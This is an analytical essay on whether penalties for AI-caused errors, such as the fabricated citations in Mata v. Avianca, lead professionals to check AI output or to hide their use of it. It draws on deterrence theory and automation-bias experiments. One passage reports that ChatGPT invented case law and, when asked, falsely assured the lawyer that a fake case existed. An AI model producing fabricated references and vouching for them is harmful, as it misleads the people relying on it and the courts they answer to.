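# Do Professional Sanctions for AI Errors Produce Lasting Checking or Concealment?

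## What is punished, and what would count as better checking

Courts, professional regulators, journals and research repositories impose formal penalties, or sanctions, on people who put false AI output into their work. Judges fine lawyers, journals retract papers, and arXiv, a repository for scientific manuscripts, suspends authors. The best-known error they punish is the hallucinated citation, which is a reference, quotation or legal holding that an AI system invented and someone presented as real. A sanction may lead professionals to check AI output against an independent source before relying on it. It may also lead them to hide their use of AI, and the two results can look much the same from the outside.

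### The Avianca case

In June 2023, a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, issued the first federal decision on hallucinated citations, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine.

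Schwartz's first prompt asked the chatbot to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the treaty's time limit. The reply supported the argument but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law and specific holdings, and at one point wrote "show me more cases". The chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up". Schwartz quoted from the excerpts without ever having the full text of a decision. Because he could not appear in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases.

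Later accounts disagree about how many cases were fake. The lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions. Castel found that a seventh citation, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, "does not exist as cited." The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but in a different year and on a different question. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a law review article on such filings, puts the total at nine, the same number of decisions that Castel ordered the lawyers to produce.

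That order came after Avianca's lawyers had told the court, two weeks after the filing, that they could not find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. The judge could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached excerpts of the fake decisions and attributed their incompleteness to an unnamed "online database". It did not mention ChatGPT, or that Schwartz had already looked for the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. Schwartz admitted the source only on May 25, after the judge had threatened sanctions. Even then he described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, though he conceded at the hearing that it had been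 his research.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April. He dwelt on the cover-up partly for a legal reason. Nobody had asked for sanctions, so he was acting on his own initiative. In the federal courts of New York, a judge who does that must find bad faith, meaning that the lawyer knew the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. Sloppy research alone would not have been enough. Schwartz met the standard because he had strong grounds to suspect that *Varghese* did not exist and chose not to confirm it.

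In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) read the case as a penalty for persistence and conscious avoidance, not for the first use of ChatGPT. This reading is right about Schwartz but fits LoDuca less well, because the judge held that signing the March brief without any inquiry was already an act of bad faith. A lawyer who had not checked at all was therefore open to sanctions from the day of filing, though one who had checked badly and then admitted the mistake might have escaped them.

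### Why language models invent references

A language model learns from a large body of text which strings of words are likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training leads to false statements even when the text contains no errors. Their proof relates writing statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model will misclassify some share of an even mix of valid and false statements, and when it writes statements itself, it will produce errors at roughly twice that rate or more.

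The size of the share depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' result implies that a model trained only on that text will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The volume and page of a court decision seem to be arbitrary facts, like a person's birthday, since little in the name of a case predicts them. The format of a citation, however, is fixed. ChatGPT gave *Varghese* a panel of three real judges, but the docket number and Federal Reporter citation it supplied belonged to other cases.

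Further training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. The tests, they say, award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Fabrication rates vary a good deal by model. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early measurement by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of the academic references GPT-3.5 produced were entirely fabricated, against 18% for its successor GPT-4. Both models are now outdated, but the drop between them matters for any later count of errors, because fewer false citations can reach a court or a journal even if nobody is checking more.

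### How a sanction and a retraction work

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A fake opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a paper after learning it is wrong breaks the rule again.

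The opposing side can ask for a sanction, but must first give the lawyer 21 days, known as the safe harbor, to withdraw or correct the paper and avoid any penalty. A judge can also order the lawyer to explain why the paper does not break the rule, as happened to LoDuca, and then no safe harbor applies. Rodriguez traces these arrangements to a series of policy changes. Until 1983 judges had to find bad faith and seldom punished anyone. The 1983 version substituted a test of reasonableness and made sanctions compulsory, and critics complained that it frightened lawyers away from novel arguments. In 1993 the rule-makers made sanctions optional again and added the safe harbor. The Federal Judicial Center, which surveyed lawyers and judges about the 1993 change, wrote that it also made deterrence the sole purpose of sanctions. A judge may impose only as much as will deter a repetition.

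Rodriguez would take hallucinated citations out of the safe harbor, so that opponents report them to the court at once, and would drop the bad-faith requirement. But without the safe harbor, lawyers would have less to gain from withdrawing a false citation, because they could no longer escape sanctions by doing so.

A retraction marks a published paper as unreliable. Its official purpose is to correct the literature, whatever it does to the authors' reputations. An editor who receives a credible complaint investigates, then corrects the paper, retracts it or leaves it alone. If the inquiry will take months, the editor may publish an "expression of concern" in the meantime to warn readers. In 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, revised its retraction guidance. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third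 parties, and more*, editors should retract as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, without waiting for the authors to cooperate. The new grounds for retraction include the "undisclosed involvement" of AI.

That ground concerns disclosure of AI use, whether or not anyone checked the output. A rule can instead require people to certify that they checked. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* make anyone who signs a court document represent that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", however the signer found them. Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, asked the federal rules committee to consider a similar addition to Rule 11.

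### Over-reliance and deterrence

Long before chatbots, researchers studied why people fail to check machines. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how a president of Tesla missed his motorway exits while testing the company's driver-assistance system because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" for both, but the remedies may differ, because a complacent person has stopped watching the system, while a biased person may be watching it and still believe its output.

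Over-reliance on an automated aid leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Schwartz made a commission error. When he began to doubt *Varghese*, he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. He was trying to check the output without comparing it with an independent source. LoDuca's failure had little to do with automation, because he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years.

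Restrepo and colleagues add that a run of correct output may be a hazard, because a lawyer who finds the first paragraphs accurate may relax just before the first invented case. Their evidence is a simulated brief and a much simplified model of one part of a language model, so the claim about lawyers remains a conjecture.

Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the person punished, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else. Castel named both as aims. He also thought the two lawyers were unlikely to repeat their conduct, given their remorse and the publicity, so the main purpose left for the $5,000 penalty was general deterrence.

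### Checking and hiding are separate choices

A person who uses AI decides whether to check its output and whether to be open about using it. Concealment means hiding the use of AI or, after someone has found an error, hiding how it arose. Of the examples below, only the one at the bottom right comes from a real case.

| | Open about AI | Hides AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks** | A lawyer tells the court that AI drafted the brief, having read every cited case in a legal database. | A researcher looks up every reference that an AI tool suggested, then tells the journal that no AI was involved. |
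| **Does not check** | A lawyer puts an AI notice on the first page and files the draft unread. | Schwartz and LoDuca file invented cases, then attribute the excerpts to an "online database". |

Different rules apply to different people in this table. Restrepo and colleagues report that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. The lawyer who files an unread draft with that notice has obeyed the disclosure rule but broken Rule 11. The researcher's paper is open to retraction under COPE's guidance even if all its references are correct. A penalty can therefore improve checking but not disclosure, or disclosure but not checking. It might move people from the bottom row to the top, or only from left to right.

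### What would show a lasting change

The obvious measure, the number of hallucinated citations on record, is the product of four quantities:

recorded errors = *N* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted documents, *h* the average number of false citations the AI puts into each draft, *c* the share of them that checking removes, and *d* the share of the rest that somebody catches and records. A sanction that works as intended raises *c*, but the record shows only the product *Nh*(1 − *c*)*d*.

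Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year. The AI puts one false citation in every ten drafts, checking removes half of them, and opponents or judges catch half of the rest, so the record contains 25 errors. If lawyers later file 4,000 such briefs and checking removes 80% of the false citations, the record contains 40 errors, although errors per filed brief have fallen by 60%. The growth in court cases since 2023 therefore does not by itself prove that checking hasn't improved. Recorded errors can also fall without better checking. If lawyers in the first year hid their use of AI so well that courts caught only a fifth of the remaining errors, the count would drop from 25 to 10. A more accurate AI model would also lower the count.

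Good evidence of a lasting habit would be a fall in errors per AI-assisted document that persists long after the penalty, among people using comparable tools. It would have to come from a random sample of documents, including those that no opponent had challenged, and cover errors that nobody usually looks for, such as misstated holdings. Of the genuine cases in the Avianca brief, Castel found only one that fully supported the point it was cited for, and another that did so in part. A database search can show within a minute that an invented case like *Varghese* doesn't exist, but finding a misstated holding requires reading the case. If invented cases disappeared from court filings while misstated ones stayed as common, lawyers would have learned little beyond how to avoid the errors that get people fined.

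One sign of concealment would be a fall in declared use of AI after a well-publicised penalty, while anonymous surveys or analysis of the texts themselves showed actual use holding steady. Another would be people caught with an error giving false accounts of its origin, as Schwartz did. Failing to mention AI use is weaker evidence of concealment. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work, and those appearing before a court with no disclosure rule may see no reason to mention it.

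Court dockets, retraction notices and lists of suspended authors contain only the errors that somebody caught. The Avianca citations came to light because the airline's lawyers had a motive to look them up. The same citations might have gone unnoticed in an unopposed motion, or in a paper whose reviewers did not check the references. These records also omit people who check carefully and say nothing about AI. Retraction notices are even less complete, because some state only that the journal has retracted the paper, as COPE's chair complained to Retraction Watch. Laboratory experiments on accountability can avoid the problem of uncaught errors, because an experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there are, but the participants do not have a licence or a career at stake.

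## What deterrence theory predicts about penalties, checking and hiding

Deterrence theory assumes that professionals weigh the time and effort of checking against the risk of a penalty. It predicts which changes would lead to more checking and which to more hiding, but it cannot show what lawyers and researchers do in practice.

### When checking pays

Suppose a lawyer has an AI-written draft and must decide whether to check it. Let *e* be the chance that the unchecked draft contains an error, *q* the chance that someone catches a filed error and a penalty follows, and *F* the penalty in dollars. Checking costs *c*, mostly in time, and removes the error. (Here *c* is a sum of money, and no longer the share of errors that checking removes.) A lawyer who files without checking loses *e* × *q* × *F* on average, so checking pays when

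*c* < *e* × *q* × *F*

Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of containing an error (*e* = 0.2), the chance of getting caught if it does is 30% (*q* = 0.3), the fine is $5,000 (*F*), as in the Avianca case, and checking costs $600 (*c*). The expected penalty is $300, half the cost of checking, so a lawyer who cares only about money files the draft without checking it. Tripling the fine to $15,000 raises the expected penalty to $900, which makes checking the less expensive choice. Tripling the chance of getting caught to 90% has the same effect.

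If the other numbers stay the same, the fine has to exceed $10,000 before checking costs less than the expected penalty. Rodriguez, whose criticism of Rule 11 also assumes that lawyers weigh costs and benefits in much the same way, found that federal judges had fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500 for hallucinated citations. Even a $7,500 fine gives an expected penalty of only $450. Orders to pay the other side's legal costs can be far larger. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida case, a lawyer who had filed invented material in four related lawsuits had to pay $85,567.75. If every lawyer expected to pay that much when caught, the expected penalty would be many times the cost of checking, but Rodriguez found few awards of legal costs.

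### Certainty and severity

The model adapts the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, proposed that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time would. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. This model adds the chance *e* because a lawyer who skips checking risks committing an offence and does not know whether one has occurred.

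In the example, tripling the fine had the same effect as tripling the chance of getting caught. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will fear a 30% chance of losing $15,000 more than a 90% chance of losing $5,000, although the average loss is $4,500 in both cases. People who dislike risk should therefore respond more to severity than to certainty, and only people who like risk should respond more to certainty. Judges commonly held that certainty mattered more, and early estimates for seven serious crimes supported this view. Becker concluded that offenders must on balance like risk.

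It would be odd to assume that lawyers have a taste for gambling, and *Deterrence*, in which the criminologist Nagin restates the conclusions of his 2013 review, offers an explanation that doesn't require one. Getting caught has consequences of its own, such as censure by friends and family and the loss of social standing, and these may be far worse than the official punishment and depend little on its size. Suppose exposure costs our lawyer $4,000 in lost reputation on top of the $5,000 fine. The expected loss is then $540, still just too little to make checking pay. Tripling the fine raises it to $1,140, but tripling the chance of getting caught raises it to $1,620, because that also triples the chance of losing the $4,000.

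Nagin's evidence comes from policing and prisons. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides. He concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, rather than the certainty of punishment as a whole. The chance of punishment is the product of several chances, of which apprehension is the first, and almost all the evidence concerns that one. For a false citation, *q* = 0.3 might mean that somebody looks the case up half the time, that three quarters of those who find nothing tell the judge, and that the judge then imposes a penalty in 80% of cases. On Nagin's reading, a court that wanted a higher *q* would do better to have more citations looked up than to fine a larger share of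 the lawyers it already catches.

His findings on severity are harder to apply here. They mostly concern long prison sentences, and Nagin thinks the first increments of punishment deter much more than later ones. In an experiment on people who had not paid court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Fines of a few thousand dollars are at the low end of the scale, so raising them might still have a real effect.

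### Spending money on not getting caught

Catching offenders is expensive, while collecting fines costs very little. Becker showed that society therefore loses least by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it. Courts could apply this by checking a handful of citations a year and imposing ruinous fines on the lawyers responsible for false ones.

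Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, pointed out that offenders can also spend money to lower their chance of getting caught, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Leaving reputation aside, suppose our lawyer can spend $250 worth of time rewording the draft so that it no longer reads like a chatbot's work, which cuts the chance of getting caught from 30% to 10%. The average cost of each option then depends on the fine.

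| Fine | File unchecked | File unchecked and hide | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $300 | $350 | $600 |
| $15,000 | $900 | $550 | $600 |
| $30,000 | $1,800 | $850 | $600 |

At $5,000 the lawyer neither checks nor hides. Tripling the fine was enough to make the lawyer check when hiding was impossible, but now it makes the lawyer hide. Checking costs the lawyer least only when the fine is above $17,500. A moderate increase in fines could therefore make lawyers more secretive without making them more careful. This result depends on hiding being cheap and effective, which it often isn't. Rewording a brief will not stop an opponent, or a court's software, from looking up the cases in it. If every citation were searched this way, a fine of little more than $3,000 would be enough to make checking for invented cases worthwhile.

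Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) argues that a heavier penalty discourages the offence but gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up. Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's model and describes conditions in which the maximum fine, rather than a moderate one, is still best. One condition is that offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the state punishes than to how harshly. Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* argues that the expense of hiding is a burden on offenders and can sometimes replace a punishment that costs society more, such as prison. This argument fits burglars better than lawyers, because a court that fines a lawyer saves no prison costs and wants briefs it can rely on.

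### Admitting an error or lying about it

Once someone questions a citation, the lawyer faces a different choice, whether to admit the mistake or lie about it. Suppose that admitting it costs $2,000, lying and being exposed costs $10,000, and lying and being believed by the judge costs $500, the cost of going through the inquiry. If *r* is the chance of exposure, lying costs $500 + *r* × $9,500 on average, which is cheaper than admitting the mistake when *r* is below about 16%.

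With these numbers, a court could lower the break-even chance to about 8% by adding $10,000 to the penalty for an exposed lie, bringing it to $20,000. Cutting the cost of admission by $1,000 instead, to $1,000, would lower the chance further, to about 5%. If admission cost no more than a believed lie, lying would never pay.

Sanchirico has another reason to doubt penalties for cover-ups: they discourage some offenders from covering up but give those who still do it more reason to do it well. When an exposed lie costs $10,000, cutting the chance of exposure from 10% to 5% is worth $475 to the liar. When it costs $20,000, the same cut is worth $975. He would prefer procedures that make lies harder to sustain, especially those that exploit the limits of people's memory and reasoning and the fragility of agreements between conspirators. Castel's order to produce copies of the decisions is a fair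 example, since it forced Schwartz and LoDuca either to confess or to hand over excerpts that anyone could test. Stanley (1995) takes the opposite view and would tie penalties partly to the amount of concealment, if courts can measure it cheaply.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, made the case for reducing penalties for people who report themselves before they are caught. They found that self-reporting saves the authorities the expense of finding these people and gives them a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The discount need not weaken deterrence much. A lawyer who discovers a false citation in a filed brief expects to lose 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500 by keeping quiet. If the court charges $1,400 for a voluntary report, reporting is slightly cheaper, and the expected penalty for not checking drops only from $300 to $280, even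 if every lawyer who filed a false citation later finds and reports it. Leniency for lawyers who admit errors and aviation's protected reporting of mistakes follow a similar logic.

The discount for self-reporting is hard to apply to AI errors. A factory owner usually knows about a chemical spill, but a lawyer who never opened the cited cases doesn't know there is an error to report. The discount can only help people who learn of the error after filing, often because an opponent has just told them that the case cannot be found, and by then much of the saving on detection is gone.

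### Keeping quiet about AI

People can also start hiding their use of AI before any error occurs. Suppose disclosing it always costs the user $200, perhaps because a client demands a lower bill or a reviewer trusts the work less, while the penalty for undisclosed use is $5,000 but only one in fifty users who stay silent pays it. Silence then costs $100 on average, which is less than the cost of disclosure, so the user doesn't disclose.

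Neither *e* nor *c* enters this calculation. A researcher who has verified every reference has the same $100 incentive not to disclose AI use as one who has verified none. A careless user also has other considerations, but they pull in opposite directions. Disclosure invites readers to look up the references, but an invented reference that somebody finds will reveal the AI use anyway. On this theory, then, a low disclosure rate is weak evidence of how much users check. A harsher penalty for false citations might even reduce disclosure, if users come to expect that disclosing will prompt readers to look for them.

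### Why people may check only what gets punished

This section has so far treated checking as a single act that removes every error, but an invented case is much quicker to find than a misstated holding. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, observes that testing whether a cited passage exists takes almost no effort, while checking work that calls for judgement can take nearly as much effort as doing it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model with a similar pattern, in which early checks find the obvious errors and later ones require expensive steps such as consulting an expert.

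Suppose the 20% risk in the original example consists of a 10% risk of an invented case and a 10% risk of a misstated holding, and that no draft contains both. Half of the invented cases are caught and punished, but only a tenth of the misstated holdings are. Looking up the cases costs $50, and reading them costs the remaining $550. The expected penalty is still $300, but $250 of it now comes from invented cases and $50 from misstated holdings. The lawyer looks up the cases, spending $50 to avoid $250 in expected penalties, but does not read them.

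In this version a $5,000 fine still changes behaviour, as would any fine above $1,000. Tripling the fine was enough to produce a full check in the earlier version, but here it would not lead to any reading, because the expected penalty for misstated holdings rises only to $150. The fine would have to exceed $55,000 to make reading worthwhile. In 1,000 such drafts, punished errors would fall from 60 to 10 while actual errors fell only from 200 to 100, so a court that looked only at its own sanctions would think the problem had almost gone away.

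Narrow checking is the prediction that people will check only for the kind of error that gets punished. Raskolnikov describes similar behavior among taxpayers in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*. He argues that when several ways of underpaying carry the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones the government will find hardest to detect, and that many real taxpayers do this. The parallel is loose because tax evaders make false entries deliberately, whereas careless lawyers don't choose their errors, only which errors to look for.

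The prediction could fail if lawyers tend to do both kinds of checking together. A lawyer who has opened a case to confirm that it exists may well read the relevant page, having already done most of the work of finding it. *F* also leaves out some of lawyers' reasons to read cases, above all that a misread precedent can lose the client's case. The prediction should hold best where software looks up the case and nobody opens it.

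### What happens when AI makes fewer errors

The calculations so far set *e* at 20%, but AI systems have become more accurate. If *e* falls to 2%, the fine needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $10,000 to $100,000. The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a general version of this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a more reliable system makes it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it.

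*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies an employer who cannot see how hard workers check AI output and can pay them only by the accuracy of the result. It proves that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, sustaining any given level of effort costs at least ten times as much whenever AI errors become ten times rarer. Better pay schemes, including random spot checks, may slow this growth, but the necessary payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. A fine for errors is also an incentive based on accuracy, and courts cannot raise fines without limit.

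In the simple model, a better AI can lead to more filed errors. With a fine of $15,000, checking is worthwhile as long as *e* is above about 13%. At 20%, every lawyer checks and no errors reach the court, but at 10% nobody checks and one filing in ten contains an error. The jump is this sharp because the model treats all lawyers as identical, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts a milder version of the effect. Where workers judge the error rate correctly and still find checking worthwhile, it predicts that a better AI will save them time but will not reduce the number of errors that go undetected.

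Yin and his co-authors propose that employers plant wrong AI answers in a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. If a law firm planted a false citation in one draft in ten and paid $7,000 for each one found, checking a draft would be worth an average of $700 to the reviewer, however accurate the AI was. This only works if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from the AI's own. Courts could hardly do this, since they receive the finished brief and not the AI's draft.

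Rare errors are also easier to miss. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors overlook a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying highly accurate output can become more expensive. With the tripled fine, checking was worth $900 on the assumption that it removes every error. If it removes only 60% of errors, it is worth $540, and the lawyer is better off not checking.

### Do people weigh these odds?

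The weakest assumption is that people know the odds. Becker wrote that his approach does not require perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and rough guesses are enough if they are right on average. But people's guesses about AI can be wrong in the same direction. Rodriguez notes that the Avianca lawyers did not realise ChatGPT could invent cases. They in effect put *e* at zero, so the penalty they expected was also zero, whatever the fine and however likely the court was to notice. No sanction could have deterred Schwartz from relying on the first answer, although one might have deterred him from defending it later.

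Milder over-trust has a similar effect. *Counting the Bandages* points out that users cannot observe a model's error rate directly and have to estimate it by auditing drafts. It shows that workers who underestimate the rate may not check at all, even where checking would pay. With the $15,000 fine, a lawyer who thinks the AI errs in one draft in ten, when it actually errs in one in five, will skip a $600 check that is worth $900.

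People may misjudge the penalty as well. The US Office of Justice Programs says tougher sentences fail to deter partly because offenders don't know the sanctions for particular crimes. Lawyers surely know court rules better than most burglars know sentencing law, but they may not know how often anyone looks up a citation, which they would need to know to estimate *q*.

If ignorance of *e* was the main problem, a well-publicised sanction could work more as a warning than as a threat. Lawyers learned from news of the Avianca case that chatbots invent cases, and they would have learned it whether the fine was $500 or $50,000. A warning and a threat could produce the same initial rise in checking, but a threat should work better as fines rise or as courts catch more errors. A warning should have most of its effect early, among people who had not known of the problem, and a notice from the bar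 association might work just as well.

Whether the checking lasts depends on what people learn afterwards. In the model, a fine already paid affects the next draft only if it changes what the lawyer believes or if a second offence would bring a larger penalty. Those beliefs can return to what they were before the fine. Every careless brief that passes unnoticed suggests that *q* is low, and every checked draft that turns out clean suggests that *e* is low. If one draft in five contains an error, only about 11% of lawyers who check ten drafts will find nothing wrong. If one in twenty does, about 60% will find nothing, and they may reasonably doubt that checking is worth $600 a draft.

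## Experiments on whether accountability makes people check automated advice

Experimenters can observe how people respond to penalties, which deterrence theory can only predict. The earliest experiments on accountability and automation used simulated flights, because by the 1990s cockpit computers were doing much of the work of flying.

### How often people miss an aid's errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

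Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though the gauges or map contradicted it. Only one student rejected all six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

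Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it, and on the other 12 they gave about six fewer. More than half of their errors were on those 12 events.

The students followed wrong advice even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, so over-trust in the ordinary sense doesn't explain this. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in advising on them, but its users put both figures at about 82% or slightly less. The Avianca lawyers, by contrast, had in effect assumed there was no chance of an error. The students could have checked the advice by glancing at a gauge, though they also had to attend to the joystick.

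The more often students thought the aid gave bad advice, the fewer commission errors they made (a correlation of −0.44). Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more of these errors (0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flights, so those who had stopped watching the gauges may just have been describing what they had done.

Skitka also tested whether people who follow wrong advice have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or never looked at it. She gave 70 other students a written description of an emergency in which an aircraft's computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges indicated the other. The students made 18 choices, each with different stated odds that the computer and the gauges were right. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.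 She concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to look at the contrary evidence.

If that holds for lawyers, getting them to check a legal database should remove most invented cases, because few people will keep believing in a case they can't find. Schwartz, who kept defending *Varghese*, is an exception.

### Instructions, prompts and a second person

Many organisations respond to AI errors by telling staff to verify the output or by adding a second reviewer. Skitka tested both remedies on another 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone while the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot and the other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Skitka told some crews that they could verify the aid's advice and others that they had to. Another group was also told to verify, and got a short lesson on omission and commission errors.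 Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The second crew member and the "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to commission errors. Crews who had the lesson followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 for those who had only the order to verify. The explanation therefore had an effect that the order alone did not. This fits the idea that a well-publicised sanction may work more by warning people about errors than by threatening them, but even crews who had the lesson followed wrong advice more than 40% of the time.

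The result for pairs is discouraging for law firms that count on a second signature. Earlier research had given reason to expect it, because people often put less effort into a task when they share it. In one study that Skitka cites, groups of three watching for flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. LoDuca, who signed the Avianca brief without opening any of the cases, was in a similar position to a second crew member, though he was not watching the chatbot.

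### Students who expect to explain themselves

The students in these experiments did not have to answer to anyone for their performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. Feeling accountable differs from being held accountable by an experimenter, and the difference mattered when the same researchers later studied pilots.

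Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a clearer test in 2000, again with students flying simulated flights with an imperfect aid. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) describe the design and results in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*. The experimenters held different groups of students accountable for speed, accuracy, overall performance or nothing. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Lower error rates went with more verification, so the students seem to have improved by checking and not just by distrusting the aid.

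Mosier and colleagues report no such benefit when people were accountable for speed. A junior lawyer whose supervisor mainly asks when the draft will be ready is also accountable for speed, which gives the lawyer no reason to open the cases. The students' extra checking also took no significant time. Looking up a case name is nearly as quick, but reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer.

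In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability may have helped them catch the less reliable aid's mistakes. The closed gap is weaker evidence of this than a fall in errors would be, because the gap would also close if accountable students did worse with the better aid. People using an aid that errs at least one time in five are also constantly reminded to be careful, unlike people using a good language model.

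Most of these studies had an experimenter nearby, whereas lawyers and researchers usually check their work alone. Wilkins (2019) tried to remove the experimenter's influence in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven outcomes, which were how many resources they shared and each player's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and no outcome measured whether people noticed a machine's error. Accountability may therefore influence people who are working alone, but the experiment is poor evidence that it makes them check automated advice.

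### Airline pilots

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested accountability on experienced airline pilots in a study published in 1998. They told the accountable pilots that they would monitor and evaluate their use of the automated systems, record their performance, and ask them to justify it in an interview. They told the other pilots that they were studying the pilot's role in automated cockpits, and that a broken computer would prevent them from collecting any performance data. For these pilots, they also switched off the monitors at the observation station and pointed the video camera away.

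Holding pilots accountable in this way had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability in a questionnaire afterwards were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer omission errors. Mosier and colleagues infer that professionals have to internalise accountability for it to work, rather than have it imposed on them, and they want airlines to build a culture that supports this.

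That inference goes further than the evidence. The experimenters controlled which pilots were made accountable but not which ones felt accountable, so the link between that feeling and checking is only a correlation. Suppose half of all pilots are careful, and 80% of them double-check and 80% feel accountable, while both figures are 30% for the rest. Even if feeling accountable has no influence on checking in either group, 66% of the pilots who feel accountable will double-check, against 41% of those who don't. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to report feeling accountable.

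The 1996 paper doesn't settle the matter. It has the same four authors, one of its two groups of participants may have been these pilots, and it also reports an effect of perceived accountability.

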